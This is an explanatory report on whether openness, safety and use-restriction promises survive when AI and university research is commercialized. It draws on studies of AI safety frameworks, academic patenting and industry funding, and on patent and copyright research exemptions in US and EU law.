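# Do research commitments survive when AI work is commercialized?

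## What counts as a research commitment, and what changes when the work is sold?

A research commitment is a promise about openness, safety or permitted use that a group makes before its work earns significant commercial revenue. University laboratories, nonprofit institutes and young AI companies all make such promises. Many of them later commercialize the same work by licensing a patent, founding a company, launching a product or taking investors' money. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and now runs a for-profit business. Once a group has something to sell, keeping its promise may mean giving up substantial revenue, and the people who made the promise may no longer decide whether to keep it.

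### Three kinds of promise

Openness promises concern whether outsiders may see and reuse papers, data, code, or the weights of a trained AI model. Weights are the model's numerical parameters, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Safety promises concern precautions, such as testing a model before release or halting its training if safeguards are not ready. Use restrictions forbid specific uses of a technology, for example in weapons or in editing human embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

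These promises can conflict. A group that publishes its model's weights keeps its promise of openness but gives up most of its practical ability to stop misuse.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries about AI, defines a commitment as a pledge to take, or not to take, some future action. It counts as credible only if the adversaries believe it. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, urges companies to make clear whether they are explaining a plan or committing to it. It also recommends conditional commitments for burdensome steps that help only if everyone takes them. In these, a company promises to act once it has assurance that all its leading rivals will. A company that doesn't act because a rival refused has not broken such a promise.

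### Who can change a promise, and who can enforce it

An enforcer is a person or body with both the legal right and the motive to make someone keep a promise. The form of the promise largely determines who the enforcer is.

A public statement is the weakest form of commitment, because its author can change it alone by editing a web page. Even so, it may have some legal force. Seven AI companies agreed to a list of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could enforce them. The FTC can challenge statements that mislead consumers, and the states have almost the same power. The FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes, though most of its privacy cases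 ended in settlements. But because the offence is misleading consumers, the agency would have a much weaker case against a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it. A scientist who was relying on the next dataset may also not be a consumer.

An internal policy binds staff, but managers or the board can rewrite it at will, and outsiders have no standing to object. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes even the leading AI companies' published safety policies this way, because the companies define the risks, judge their own compliance, revise the text unilaterally and answer to no outside forum.

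A contract adds a second party to a commitment. Neither party can change the terms alone, and either can sue over a breach. The public usually cannot sue, even over a clause meant to protect it. The contracts that matter most here are licences, which give permission, often on conditions, to do what the owner of a patent or copyright could otherwise forbid. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for about twenty years. An exclusive licence gives permission to only one company.

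A corporate charter is the founding document that sets out a company's purpose. A nonprofit's charter commits it to a mission. The nonprofit may charge for its work and run a surplus, but it has no shareholders and cannot pay the surplus out as profit. In the United States, a state attorney general usually enforces a charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

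A company can change the public benefit in its Delaware charter, which is not a "forever" contract, as the legal textbook site Open Casebook puts it. The board must propose the amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it, so new investors who hold a majority can rewrite the benefit if the board agrees. Only shareholders may sue over the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Under the Delaware Code, directors also owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, so patients named in a drug company's charter cannot sue to enforce it.

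Only a legislature can change a statute, and a regulator or prosecutor can enforce it whether or not the company still agrees. But a statute may cover less than the company's promise does. California now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework (their rules for testing models and responding to danger). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that developers who make a material change to the framework have thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. A company can meet this requirement even if the new version promises less than the old one.

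### What each transition changes

A commercial transition is the step that turns research into business. Six are common, and they differ in what they change.

| Transition | Ownership and control | Capital and directors' duties | Competitors, customers and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The university keeps the patent; a company controls the product | The company pays for development, and its directors answer to its own shareholders | Customers deal with the company; the researchers mostly stay put |
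| Spinout (a company founded to exploit the research) | Founders, investors and often the university hold shares | The company needs money before it has sales; founders who join the board take on duties to the company | Some researchers leave the university; the company now has rivals |
| Product launch | No change | Revenue starts, and so do the costs of serving users | Customers want reliability and new features; rivals study whatever the company publishes |
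| For-profit conversion | Investors gain a stake in what a nonprofit controlled | The company can sell shares; directors must weigh shareholders' returns | Staff may hold shares and gain from growth |
| Takeover | One buyer gains control | The buyer sets the budget and can replace the board | The work serves the buyer's customers; founders may leave |
| Stock-market listing | Shares pass to the public and change hands daily | The company can raise far more, and must report its results regularly | Rivals read the filings; staff can sell their shares |

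AI groups needed very large amounts of capital early on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, dates the race to make money from AI to the debut of ChatGPT in November 2022; within a few months Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, in an abstract posted by LexBlog, find a built-in conflict at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, which both raise funds from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians of the mission decide how much profit to give up for it.

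Competition also adds pressure, because a company that spends less on safety can undercut one that spends more. This pressure can weaken a commitment even if no one decides to break it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are reversing the burden of proof on safety, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. As its launch schedule slipped, NASA had gradually stopped having to show that a launch was safe, and engineers who urged caution had to prove it was unsafe. The paper's evidence comes from a handful of disasters that investigators documented unusually well, so it helps explain how safety rules erode but is a poor basis for estimating how often they do.

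### Five outcomes

After a transition, a commitment has one of five outcomes:

- Kept: the promisor does what it said it would do.
- Narrowed: the promise still stands but covers fewer products, uses or people.
- Made conditional: the promise now depends on something that the original did not mention, such as what a competitor does.
- Dropped: the promisor withdraws the promise, or simply acts against it.
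- Not yet tested: the occasion for keeping the promise has not arisen. A pledge to halt training at a level of danger that no model has reached is an example.

Zhu uses a finer scheme to compare the wording of successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks, classifying each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or added. The five outcomes also cover conduct, since a company can leave a commitment's wording unchanged for years while ignoring it. The same promise can also have different outcomes for different products.

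### An invented example

Suppose a university group trains Tern, a model that designs enzymes, and makes three promises when it releases the first version. The group will publish the weights of every version, have outside biologists test each version before release to see whether it could help someone make a toxin, and prohibit military use of Tern. Two years later, several members of the group start a company, and the university gives the company an exclusive licence to its patent on the method behind the model.

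In the first case, the promises are only sentences on the group's web page, and the company, a new legal entity, never made them. Thousands of people already have the weights of Tern 1 and can keep using them, so the openness promise is kept for that version. Tern 2 runs only on the company's servers, for paying customers, because the investors fear that rivals would copy it. The promise is dropped for Tern 2, even if the old web page still displays it.

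The company does hire outside biologists, but its safety promise is now conditional, because its new policy lets it skip their test when a competitor has already released a similar model. Then a defence ministry asks for an enzyme that breaks down nerve agents, a purpose many people would find respectable, and the company narrows its ban on military use to a ban on weapons. Nobody outside the company has a clear right to object to any of these changes, though the FTC might have a case if the company had kept advertising the old promises to its customers.

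Now suppose the university wrote the promises into the patent licence. The company must publish the weights of each version within eighteen months of its first sale. It must not release a version until the university has the biologists' report. It must refuse military customers and put the same ban into every customer's contract. Keeping Tern 2 closed past the deadline, skipping the test and serving the ministry would all be breaches. The university could sue or end the licence, and without the licence the company could not lawfully sell anything the patent covers. The terms would normally survive a takeover as well, because the company stays bound by its contracts when its shares are sold.

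The contract still has gaps. If the university collects royalties and owns shares in the company, it has the legal right to enforce the contract but little motive to do so. The two parties can agree to delete a clause without asking the scientists who relied on it. If Tern 3 uses a method outside the patent, the company may be able to give up the licence and no longer be bound by its clauses. And the military ban binds customers through their contracts with the company, so it doesn't bind someone who downloaded Tern 1 on looser terms years earlier.

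Boltz-1 is a real example of the openness in this story. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* announced the model, which predicts the structures of interacting biological molecules. The group released its code, weights and training data under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. The founders later set up Boltz as a public benefit corporation. In *Science at the speed of inference*, published on the site of the venture capital firm a16z, they wrote that scientists need products and long-term support that academic code releases do not provide. The license keeps the released model open whatever the company does next, but it does not ban harmful uses or oblige the company to release later models.

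### Limits of the evidence

News coverage overrepresents broken promises. Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled*, examined more than 430,000 statements about political pledges in 22 newspapers and found that the papers covered broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones. Yet governing parties keep most of their pledges. In Britain, they at least partly enacted over 85% of them in the years studied, according to The Conversation (2019), while fewer than one in three survey respondents believed that MPs try to keep their promises. A history of research commitments drawn from scandals would probably also overstate how often they are broken.

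Company promises complicate this because many fail without anyone noticing. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 stopped mentioning it and never disclosed a result. The media covered 48 of the successes, three of the failures, all of which the companies had admitted themselves, and none of the targets that companies stopped mentioning. We therefore can't infer that a company kept a promise from the absence of reports that it broke it.

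The sounder method is to list the promises first and then trace each one. Zhu did this for AI safety frameworks and found that the companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes, including 70% of those that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Language models did much of the coding and no second human checked it independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

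Vague commitments are also hard to assess. Research on election pledges, such as *The fulfillment of parties election pledges* (2016), counts a pledge only if it is detailed enough to test, and many research commitments would fail that rule. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies at the White House had agreed to release model weights "only when intended" but had not said how they would decide. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the same commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, which averaged 53%. A zero meant that the search had found no adequate public evidence, but most of the commitments had never included a promise to publish any. One indicator was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. The two scorers at first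 agreed on about three-quarters of their judgements. A promise that nobody can check can't usefully be classed as kept or broken.

Even a clear, well-documented retreat from a commitment may have causes other than commerce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company may revise a commitment after learning that the original was badly calibrated, or may change the public text without changing its practice. Without a record of the company's reasons, outsiders can hardly tell these cases from weakening. Some commitments are also meant to be temporary. The companies that made the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

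Governments can also push a company to abandon its commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes an FTC proposal under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it changes its system's outputs to comply with state law in a way users don't expect, and doesn't adequately tell them. The firm warns that companies' internal commitments on responsible AI also face uncertainty. A company that abandoned such a commitment next year might be responding to the FTC, its customers or both.

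The date of a change and the reason the company gave at the time help to separate these causes. A comparison with a group that faced the same new evidence and the same government but had no investors would help more. Almost no such group exists for the largest AI models, because training such a model costs more than a university or a charity can usually raise.

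## Does university research become less open when it is patented or paid for by industry?

Some academics patent their work or take industry money while others in the same field do neither, so economists can compare the two groups, a comparison they cannot make among the largest AI developers. They have found that industry sponsors often restrict what academics publish. Patents seem to do less harm, and academics who patent tend to publish more than those who don't.

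Few academics have promised openness in writing. Openness is mostly a professional norm: scientists publish their findings and give colleagues what they need to check and extend them. Journals and funders require parts of this, but their rules are patchy. For *How Do Scientists Define Openness?* (2016), Levin, Leonelli and colleagues interviewed 22 senior British life scientists in 2013 and 2014. At the time, the UK's research councils required free access to the papers they funded, but asked only for a statement of how others could get the underlying data. The interviewees thought openness also covered data, software, models and laboratory materials, so by their standard a scientist who publishes every paper on time can still withhold much of what others need.

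### Bayh-Dole and the novelty rule

Until 1980, an American university that wanted to patent an invention made with federal money had to negotiate the rights case by case. The Bayh-Dole Act, passed that year, lets the university own the patent and requires it to license the invention so that somebody develops it, as Murray and Stern (2005) explain in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* An academic reports a discovery to the university's technology transfer office, which decides whether to apply for a patent and then looks for a company to take a licence. The funding agency keeps "march-in" rights to override the patent's exclusivity, but agencies almost never use them, according to Babina, He and colleagues in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*.

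Also in 1980, the Supreme Court allowed patents on genetically modified organisms, just as biotechnology was taking off. Between 1989 and 1999, the leading US research universities received more than 6,000 life-science patents. It is hard to say how many of them resulted from the Act.

An invention must be new to be patented, and an inventor's own public disclosure can mean that it no longer counts as new. Suppose a biologist describes a new enzyme at a public conference in March. In the United States, she has until the following March to apply for a patent. In Europe, she has already lost her chance because there is no such grace period (Lipkus, Mackie and Singer, 2010, *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings*). If her university wants European rights, she can't disclose the enzyme publicly until it files.

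After filing a patent application, inventors mostly have reason to publish rather than withhold their findings. Later disclosure cannot harm the application, and a detailed paper can stop rivals from patenting the next step. It can also stop the inventor from patenting that step, so a scientist planning improvements may still hold some things back. American inventors can publish sooner by filing a provisional application, which secures a filing date while they work out exactly what to claim.

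The novelty rule therefore explains a delay but not permanent secrecy. Patents can even speed disclosure, since an inventor who could not get one might keep the invention as a trade secret. But Lipkus and colleagues cite a study by Jeremy Grushcow in which academics who were not seeking a patent presented their results at conferences over a year earlier than scientists who were. That is longer than it usually takes to prepare an application, so the rule may not be the only reason for the delay.

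### Delays and publication bans

In the 1990s the health-policy researcher David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed over 2,000 American academic life scientists. A fifth had delayed a publication by more than six months (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014, *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*). Of those, 28%, or between 5% and 6% of the whole sample, did so to slow the spread of "undesired results", a category that included both pressure from sponsors and scientists' own reluctance. In a 2006 follow-up survey, 5% of industry-funded life scientists reported a delay of more than six months for this reason, compared with 1% of those without industry funding.

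In the best-known case of sponsor pressure, Boots Pharmaceutical tried to stop researchers at the University of California, San Francisco from publishing a trial in which the company's thyroid drug, Synthroid, worked no better than cheaper generic versions.

Sponsors' contracts often let them delay or restrict publication. *Delay and secrecy*, by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, reviews several surveys of these terms. Of 210 life-science companies, 58% typically required academics to keep results confidential for more than six months. Of American university-industry research centres, 53% let companies delay publication and 35% let them delete information from papers before they are published. Companies may not always use the powers these contracts give them.

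Most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that let sponsors delay publication only briefly, usually for less than six months, to remove their own confidential information and prepare patent applications. Britain's model contracts, the Lambert Agreements, include a version that gives the sponsor control over publication if it pays the project's full economic cost. Japan lets companies censor academic papers from joint projects. Kneller and colleagues interviewed 90 companies in the four countries in 2008 and found that, outside Japan, disputes over publication were common in narrowly focused projects and rare in exploratory ones.

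The German study by Czarnitzki and colleagues covers more fields than the American surveys and measures how much of each researcher's outside money came from companies. It uses a 2008 online survey that asked researchers with doctorates at universities and nonprofit institutes whether outside funding had led to a delay in publishing their work or to a partial or complete ban on publishing it. Half of the 341 researchers with industry money reported some restriction, compared with 15% of the 515 who had only other outside funding. Delays alone were about equally common in the two groups, at 9% and 7%, but 41% of the industry-funded researchers reported partial or complete bans, compared with 7% of the others. A short wait for a patent filing therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

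Researchers who take company money may differ from others in ways that affect openness, such as doing more applied work or caring less about publishing. Czarnitzki and colleagues adjusted for field, institution, seniority and budget, and for the fact that some researchers get no outside funding. After these adjustments, a ten-percentage-point rise in industry's share of an average researcher's outside budget raised the predicted chance of a restriction from 25.3% to 29.7%.

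They also looked for factors that might push researchers towards industry money without affecting their attitude to secrecy. The main one was a low opinion of how openly referees judged European Union grant applications, and the other was gender. The link between industry money and restrictions held in this test too, but the two factors predicted industry funding only weakly, so the test adds little evidence. The authors do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

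### Does the patent itself hold back later research?

A discovery can appear in both a scientific paper and a patent. The paper usually comes out first, and the patent office may take years to grant the patent, so other scientists can read about the finding before the patent is enforceable. Murray and Stern used this gap to estimate the patent's effect. They took all 340 research articles that the journal *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found matching US patents for 169 of them. On average, the patent came about three years after the paper.

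Murray and Stern compared citations to papers on patented research before and after the patent was granted, and compared that change with the trend for similar papers without patents. After the grant, papers received 9% to 17% fewer citations than expected. In their 2007 paper, they put the fall at about 10% to 20%. The fall grew over time and was larger for papers by researchers at public institutions.

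The result held when Murray and Stern looked only at patented papers and used differences in how long their patents took to be granted. This check matters because patented papers started out with about 15% to 18% more citations a year than the others and lost that lead by the fourth year after publication, which might have happened for reasons unrelated to the patent.

Citations are an imperfect measure of openness, because fewer citations could mean that scientists avoided the research or that they kept using it but became less willing to say so. The owner's behaviour may matter more than the patent. Harvard patented the Oncomouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and licensed it to the chemical company DuPont. DuPont demanded rights over discoveries scientists made with the mouse and wanted to review their papers before publication.

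In 2005, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen asked American academic biomedical researchers what had hindered their work. Very few blamed patents for delaying or ending a project. Refused requests for materials, such as cell lines or genetically modified animals, caused more trouble. These refusals are harder to work around than patents, which academics can often ignore because the paper explains the method and the patent owner has little to gain from suing a university laboratory.

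These findings are compatible with a modest fall in citations. A survey about obstacles to researchers' projects can easily miss the projects that nobody started. A patent may also come with tighter control over materials, as it did with the Oncomouse, and a researcher would then experience the patent holder's policy as a refused request for materials.

Some academics would withhold materials from rivals even if the materials had no commercial value. Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a 2007 study of genomics and protein researchers by Walsh and others, which found no relationship between industry funding and willingness to meet requests. They also cite research linking stronger scientific competition to greater secrecy.

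### When private money replaces federal money

Babina and colleagues studied what happens when public funding suddenly shrinks. They linked 2001–2017 grant records from 22 American universities to patents, papers and tax records, covering about 18,000 people, including students and staff. Federal programmes in narrow fields sometimes temporarily lost at least 40% of their budget, often because the government favoured another programme. The economists compared people who had depended on those programmes with people whose programmes never had such a cut.

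After a cut in federal funding, researchers received about 28% less federal money but only 14% less funding in total. In fields where companies already paid for some research, private funding rose by about 29%, although that estimate is imprecise. A researcher's chance of being named as an inventor on a patent in a given year roughly doubled from about 0.23%. The number of papers fell by about 15%, and the chance of founding a high-tech company fell by about 80% of its average.

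The fall in the total number of papers is the weakest of these results. It is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for correlated outcomes among researchers in the same field. The declines in basic research papers, highly cited papers and papers in leading journals are more robust. The extra patents tended to receive few citations.

The cuts changed both the amount of funding and its source, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Less money alone should have reduced patents as well as papers, yet patents increased. A shift towards applied research would explain the rise in patents, but not the fall in high-tech start-ups, which also need applied ideas. Babina and colleagues think the best explanation is that companies claim more of the results than the government does. When a company owned a patent from this research, that company had funded the work in over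 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

The contracts fit that explanation. A federal grant usually leaves the university and its researchers free to use the results. In one contract between a company and NYU Langone Health, New York University's medical centre, the company owns the results, all information about them is confidential, and the university may use them only for its own research and teaching. Harvard's standard contract is less restrictive, but it still gives the sponsor an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to inventions that Harvard owns.

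Patenting outside the universities in the matching areas of technology did not shift after the cuts, which suggests that wider changes in those fields did not cause the results. After 27 large, temporary increases in federal funding, researchers published more and patented less, although the small number of cases makes these estimates noisy. Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier* has since warned of efforts to radically cut federal funding for university research, which makes the findings more pressing.

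### How patenting scientists can publish more

Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed the careers of academic life scientists and found that those who patented went on to publish more papers, of at least equal quality. They also saw signs that patenting scientists moved towards questions of commercial interest.

Part of the explanation is that the same discovery can produce both a patent and a paper. Half of the articles in *Nature Biotechnology* reported discoveries that were also patented, and a laboratory with many good ideas will have more of both. Azoulay and his co-authors tried to account for such differences between scientists, but even if patenting did lead scientists to publish more, that would not show that they were sharing everything. A count of papers leaves out results that a sponsor suppressed, six-month delays in publication and cell lines that other scientists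 requested but never received.

In the German data, researchers with industry money had published more journal articles on average than those with only other outside funding, about 27 compared with 22. But industry-funded researchers who reported a publication ban averaged 15, compared with 35 for those who reported no restriction. The bans may not account for all of that difference, because more than half of the researchers with bans were engineers, who may publish less in journals. Czarnitzki and colleagues also suggest that productive researchers can bargain for better terms, since a company that wants to work with a famous professor may have to let her publish.

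The studies also examine different commercial steps. Azoulay and his co-authors studied scientists who patent, many of whom presumably had public grants and remained free to publish once they had filed. Babina and colleagues studied people who had lost public money and often turned to companies. A scientist can patent an invention without giving anyone else control over her papers, but she may give up that control if she signs a sponsor's contract, whether or not a patent follows. Openness probably depends more on who pays for the research, and on what terms, than on whether the university patents it.

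### Selective sharing in synthetic biology

Scientists themselves decide much of what they share, often case by case. For *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, McLennan and Maslen (2025) interviewed 15 synthetic biologists and 7 commercialization specialists in Australia in 2021 and 2022. Synthetic biology, which redesigns living organisms for useful purposes, has promoted free sharing of its basic tools since the early 2000s. The study is too small to show how common any practice is, but it describes in detail how scientists make these choices.

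Most of the scientists distinguished fundamental knowledge, which they shared, from applications, which they kept to themselves. One gave the example of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The method is public, but a researcher who used it to build a cell strain that makes a particular chemical would keep the strain's details secret. Others offered a tool freely for research but required a licence for commercial use. The commercialization specialists were less sure that anyone could make this distinction reliably, because the value of a finding may become clear only later or depend on who holds it.

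The same person could take different positions on openness in different jobs. One scientist who worked at both a university and a start-up joked about needing two interviews because of a "split personality". Another defended companies' need for patents but added that, as an academic, they would say it should all be free. Researchers on commercially funded projects had little choice about sharing, since the contract usually forbade it without approval.

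Under university publication policies, researchers were supposed to share their work, but technology transfer offices told them to say nothing about it until a patent application had been filed. Some researchers ignored the office. One deposited plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes, in the public repository Addgene without telling the university, having decided that they had no commercial value.

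Trust and credit also affected how openly scientists shared their work. One scientist used to send material to physicists around the world in return for co-authorship on their papers, but started charging for it when recipients began passing it on without acknowledgement. Others kept their most interesting results out of conference talks because competitors had stolen ideas before.

Scientists can also appear to share their materials while refusing to. Many journals require authors to make their materials available, and laboratories often send them under a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with them. One university scientist told McLennan and Maslen that some researchers write terms so unreasonable that nobody would sign. The published paper still includes a statement that the materials are available, so anyone surveying such statements would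 count the laboratory as open.

### How far the findings reach computing

Most of this evidence comes from the life sciences. None of the studies gives separate results for computer science.

| Evidence | Who or what it covers | Relevance to computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s survey and 2006 follow-up | American academic life scientists | None directly |
| Czarnitzki and colleagues | German researchers in all fields | Any computer scientists are mixed in with other fields |
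| Murray and Stern | Papers in one biotechnology journal | None directly |
| Babina and colleagues | Grant-funded staff and students in many fields | Patents and start-ups can include computing; papers come only from PubMed, a biomedical database |
| Azoulay, Ding and Stuart | Academic life scientists | None directly |
| Walsh, Cho and Cohen | American biomedical researchers | None directly |
| McLennan and Maslen | Australian synthetic biology | Similar choices may arise over code and data |

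The novelty rule probably matters less in computing. Copyright protects code as soon as somebody writes it, and publishing the code does not forfeit that protection. Many programmers also release unfinished work on purpose. A chemistry-software researcher told Levin and colleagues that the open-source principle was to "publish early, publish often". Copying code or data also costs far less than breeding and shipping mice, so computer scientists have fewer practical excuses for refusing to share.

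Sponsors' contracts apply more easily to AI research. The University of Maryland's standard agreement defines research results to include data and software as well as inventions. The university promises to notify the sponsor of results within 60 days, and the sponsor may then negotiate an exclusive licence. A company that pays for work on an algorithm can therefore seek the same control as one that pays for work on a drug.

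Companies do not always want that control. In 2005 several American IT companies and universities, together with the Kauffman Foundation, which supports entrepreneurship, agreed on Open Innovation Principles. These allowed anyone to use software inventions from their joint research without a licence. Kneller and colleagues explain that long negotiations over intellectual property had been hindering the research. A software company can often earn more from a product built on shared tools than from owning each tool.

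The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the US military's research funder, paid for much early university computer science. In 2004 the government cut the agency's budget for such research from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more of it. Babina and colleagues mention this cut as background but do not measure its effect on openness.

They also point to Google, whose founders developed the PageRank search algorithm at Stanford while working on a federally funded digital library project. The government claimed no rights over the algorithm, so the founders were free to build a company on it. The public funding did not oblige Google to publish its later improvements. By then the researchers worked for Google, which owned their results from the start and so could keep them secret without negotiating with a university.

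## Do legal exemptions for research survive a commercial purpose?

Commercial work can also change what the law allows a researcher to do. A research exemption is a legal rule that permits, for research, an act that would otherwise infringe a right or fall under a regulation. It acts as a kind of use restriction, because the permission lasts only while the work meets the rule's definition of research. The patent owner, copyright holder or regulator may enforce that limit, and often has a strong motive to do so. Some exemptions end as soon as a company takes over the work, others last until the company has a product to sell, and one American rule protects drug companies better than universities.

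### Roche v. Bolar and the safe harbour for drug tests

American judges, rather than Congress, created the general research exemption from patents. In *Whittemore v. Cutter* (1813), Justice Joseph Story wrote that the legislature could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine "merely for philosophical experiments" or to check that it worked as described. "Philosophical" then meant roughly "scientific". Later courts mostly refused the exemption to people whose experiments served a business.

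*Roche v. Bolar* (1984) concerned Roche's patent on the active ingredient in a sleeping pill. The patent was due to expire in January 1984, and Bolar, a generic drug maker, wanted to sell a copy of the pill soon afterwards. Approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take more than two years, so in 1983 Bolar imported five kilograms of the ingredient and began the necessary tests. Roche sued, but the trial court refused to stop the tests because it considered them small in scale and experimental.

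The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears nearly all US patent cases, reversed that decision. It held that the exemption covered only amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, and that Bolar was running its tests "solely for business reasons". Bolar also argued that making generic companies wait until a patent expired to begin testing would in practice extend the owner's monopoly by years. The court replied that only Congress could fix that.

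Congress did so within five months, in the Hatch-Waxman Act. Its safe harbour lets anyone make or use a patented invention solely for purposes "reasonably related" to developing and submitting information to a federal drug regulator. In return, owners of drug patents could apply for extra years of protection to replace some of the time they lost waiting for approval. The safe harbour applies even if a company tests a drug purely to profit from it, but selling the drug before the patent expires is still infringement.

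### Madey v. Duke

The safe harbour did not cover research outside drug regulation. For that research, universities still relied on the exemption that the judges had narrowed in *Roche*. Many academics assumed that this exemption protected them, but *Madey v. Duke* (2002) showed that it mostly did not.

John Madey was a physicist at Stanford who did pioneering work on the free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast-moving electrons. He personally owned two patents that covered some of his laboratory's equipment. Duke University recruited him, and he moved the laboratory there in 1989. He ran it for almost a decade before he and the university fell out. Duke said he had managed the laboratory badly. Madey said Duke wanted to use the equipment for work outside the scope of its government funding and had turned on him when he objected. Duke removed him as director in 1997,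 and he resigned the next year. Duke kept using the equipment, so he sued for patent infringement.

The trial court sided with Duke on the exemption. It treated research, academic and experimental purposes as exempt, and relied partly on Duke's stated policy that its research was not mainly meant to develop patents and commercial applications. It also expected Madey to show that Duke's use had not been experimental.

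The Federal Circuit found fault with each of these steps. The exemption is a defence, so Duke had to prove that it applied. The trial court had also defined it too broadly, because under *Roche* even genuine research is not exempt if it furthers the user's "legitimate business". Duke's nonprofit status was not decisive, because a university has a business too. Even research with no conceivable commercial application can further that business by educating students and staff, raising the university's standing, and attracting grants, students and faculty. The judges added that Duke earned substantial revenue from licensing patents.

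The appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to apply the narrower test, and did not find Duke liable. But it is hard to think of any research by university employees that would pass that test, since teaching and research are what a university is for. A scientist tinkering with an invention at home out of curiosity has a better claim to the exemption than a laboratory studying the same invention on a public grant.

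Universities have some other defences. The US Constitution generally protects state universities from patent claims for damages, although Duke is private. When a university uses an invention for the federal government and with its consent, the patent owner must sue the government instead. But academics mostly depend on owners not bothering to sue, which may be why so few blamed patents in the survey by Walsh, Cho and Cohen. A spinout cannot safely rely on that tolerance. Its legal position may be the same on the day it opens, but it has investors' money and perhaps sales, which make it worth suing.

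### Merck v. Integra

Three years later the Supreme Court read the drug-testing safe harbour much more broadly. Integra owned patents on a short chain of amino acids that helps cells attach to their surroundings. The German company Merck KGaA was paying David Cheresh, a scientist at the nonprofit Scripps Research Institute, to study related molecules that might starve tumours by stopping new blood vessels from growing. Integra sued, and a jury awarded it $15 million. The Federal Circuit upheld the finding of infringement because it thought the safe harbour did not cover the earlier, general search for new drugs.

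The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in *Merck v. Integra* (2005). It reasoned that drug development involves a great deal of failure and that a company cannot know at the start which compounds it will submit to the FDA. The safe harbour can therefore protect laboratory and animal studies of a compound that the company later abandons. The researchers must have a reasonable basis for believing that the compound may produce a particular effect through a particular biological process, and the experiment's results must be of a kind that would belong in an FDA submission if it succeeded.

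The Court excluded from the safe harbour basic research on a compound by someone who has no particular drug in mind and no reasonable belief that the compound will have the intended effect. So after *Madey* and *Merck*, a Scripps scientist testing a molecule for a drug company may have better protection than a Duke scientist who only wants to know how it works. The Court left open whether the safe harbour covers patented research tools, such as instruments or cell lines used to study something else.

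### The broader European exemption

In most European countries, whether patent law exempts an experiment depends on what the experiment is about. The Agreement on a Unified Patent Court, which 18 EU countries apply, exempts private, non-commercial acts, and separately exempts experiments "relating to the subject-matter of the patented invention", whether or not they are commercial. In 1995 and 1997, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed companies to run clinical trials of patented drugs to learn more about them, even though the companies hoped to sell the results.

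In *Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985), the English Court of Appeal limited the exemption to trials that test a hypothesis or discover something unknown. It did not cover trials that merely demonstrate to a customer or regulator that a product works, although Britain and other countries have since added separate rules for some regulatory tests. In most countries, the general exemption covers research on an invention but not research that uses it as a tool. Under a rule like this, Duke could probably have studied how Madey's laser worked or tried to improve it, but it would have needed permission to use the laser as a light source for experiments on something else. Belgium exempts both kinds of scientific research.

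A spinout can keep the European exemption while it is experimenting on the invention, but loses it when it starts making the product for sale. This point comes much later than in the United States and is easier to observe.

### Two EU rules for copying data

Copyright matters more than patents to most AI research, because training a model usually involves copying text or images that belong to other people. EU law calls the automated analysis of such material "text and data mining", and the 2019 Copyright Directive has separate rules for research bodies and everyone else.

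Research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries and museums, may copy works to which they have lawful access to mine them for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot forbid this by contract, so a university may mine a journal it subscribes to whatever the publisher's terms say. The university may also keep the copies securely for research, including to verify its results. To qualify, a research organisation must have research as a primary goal and either be not-for-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a state-recognised public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

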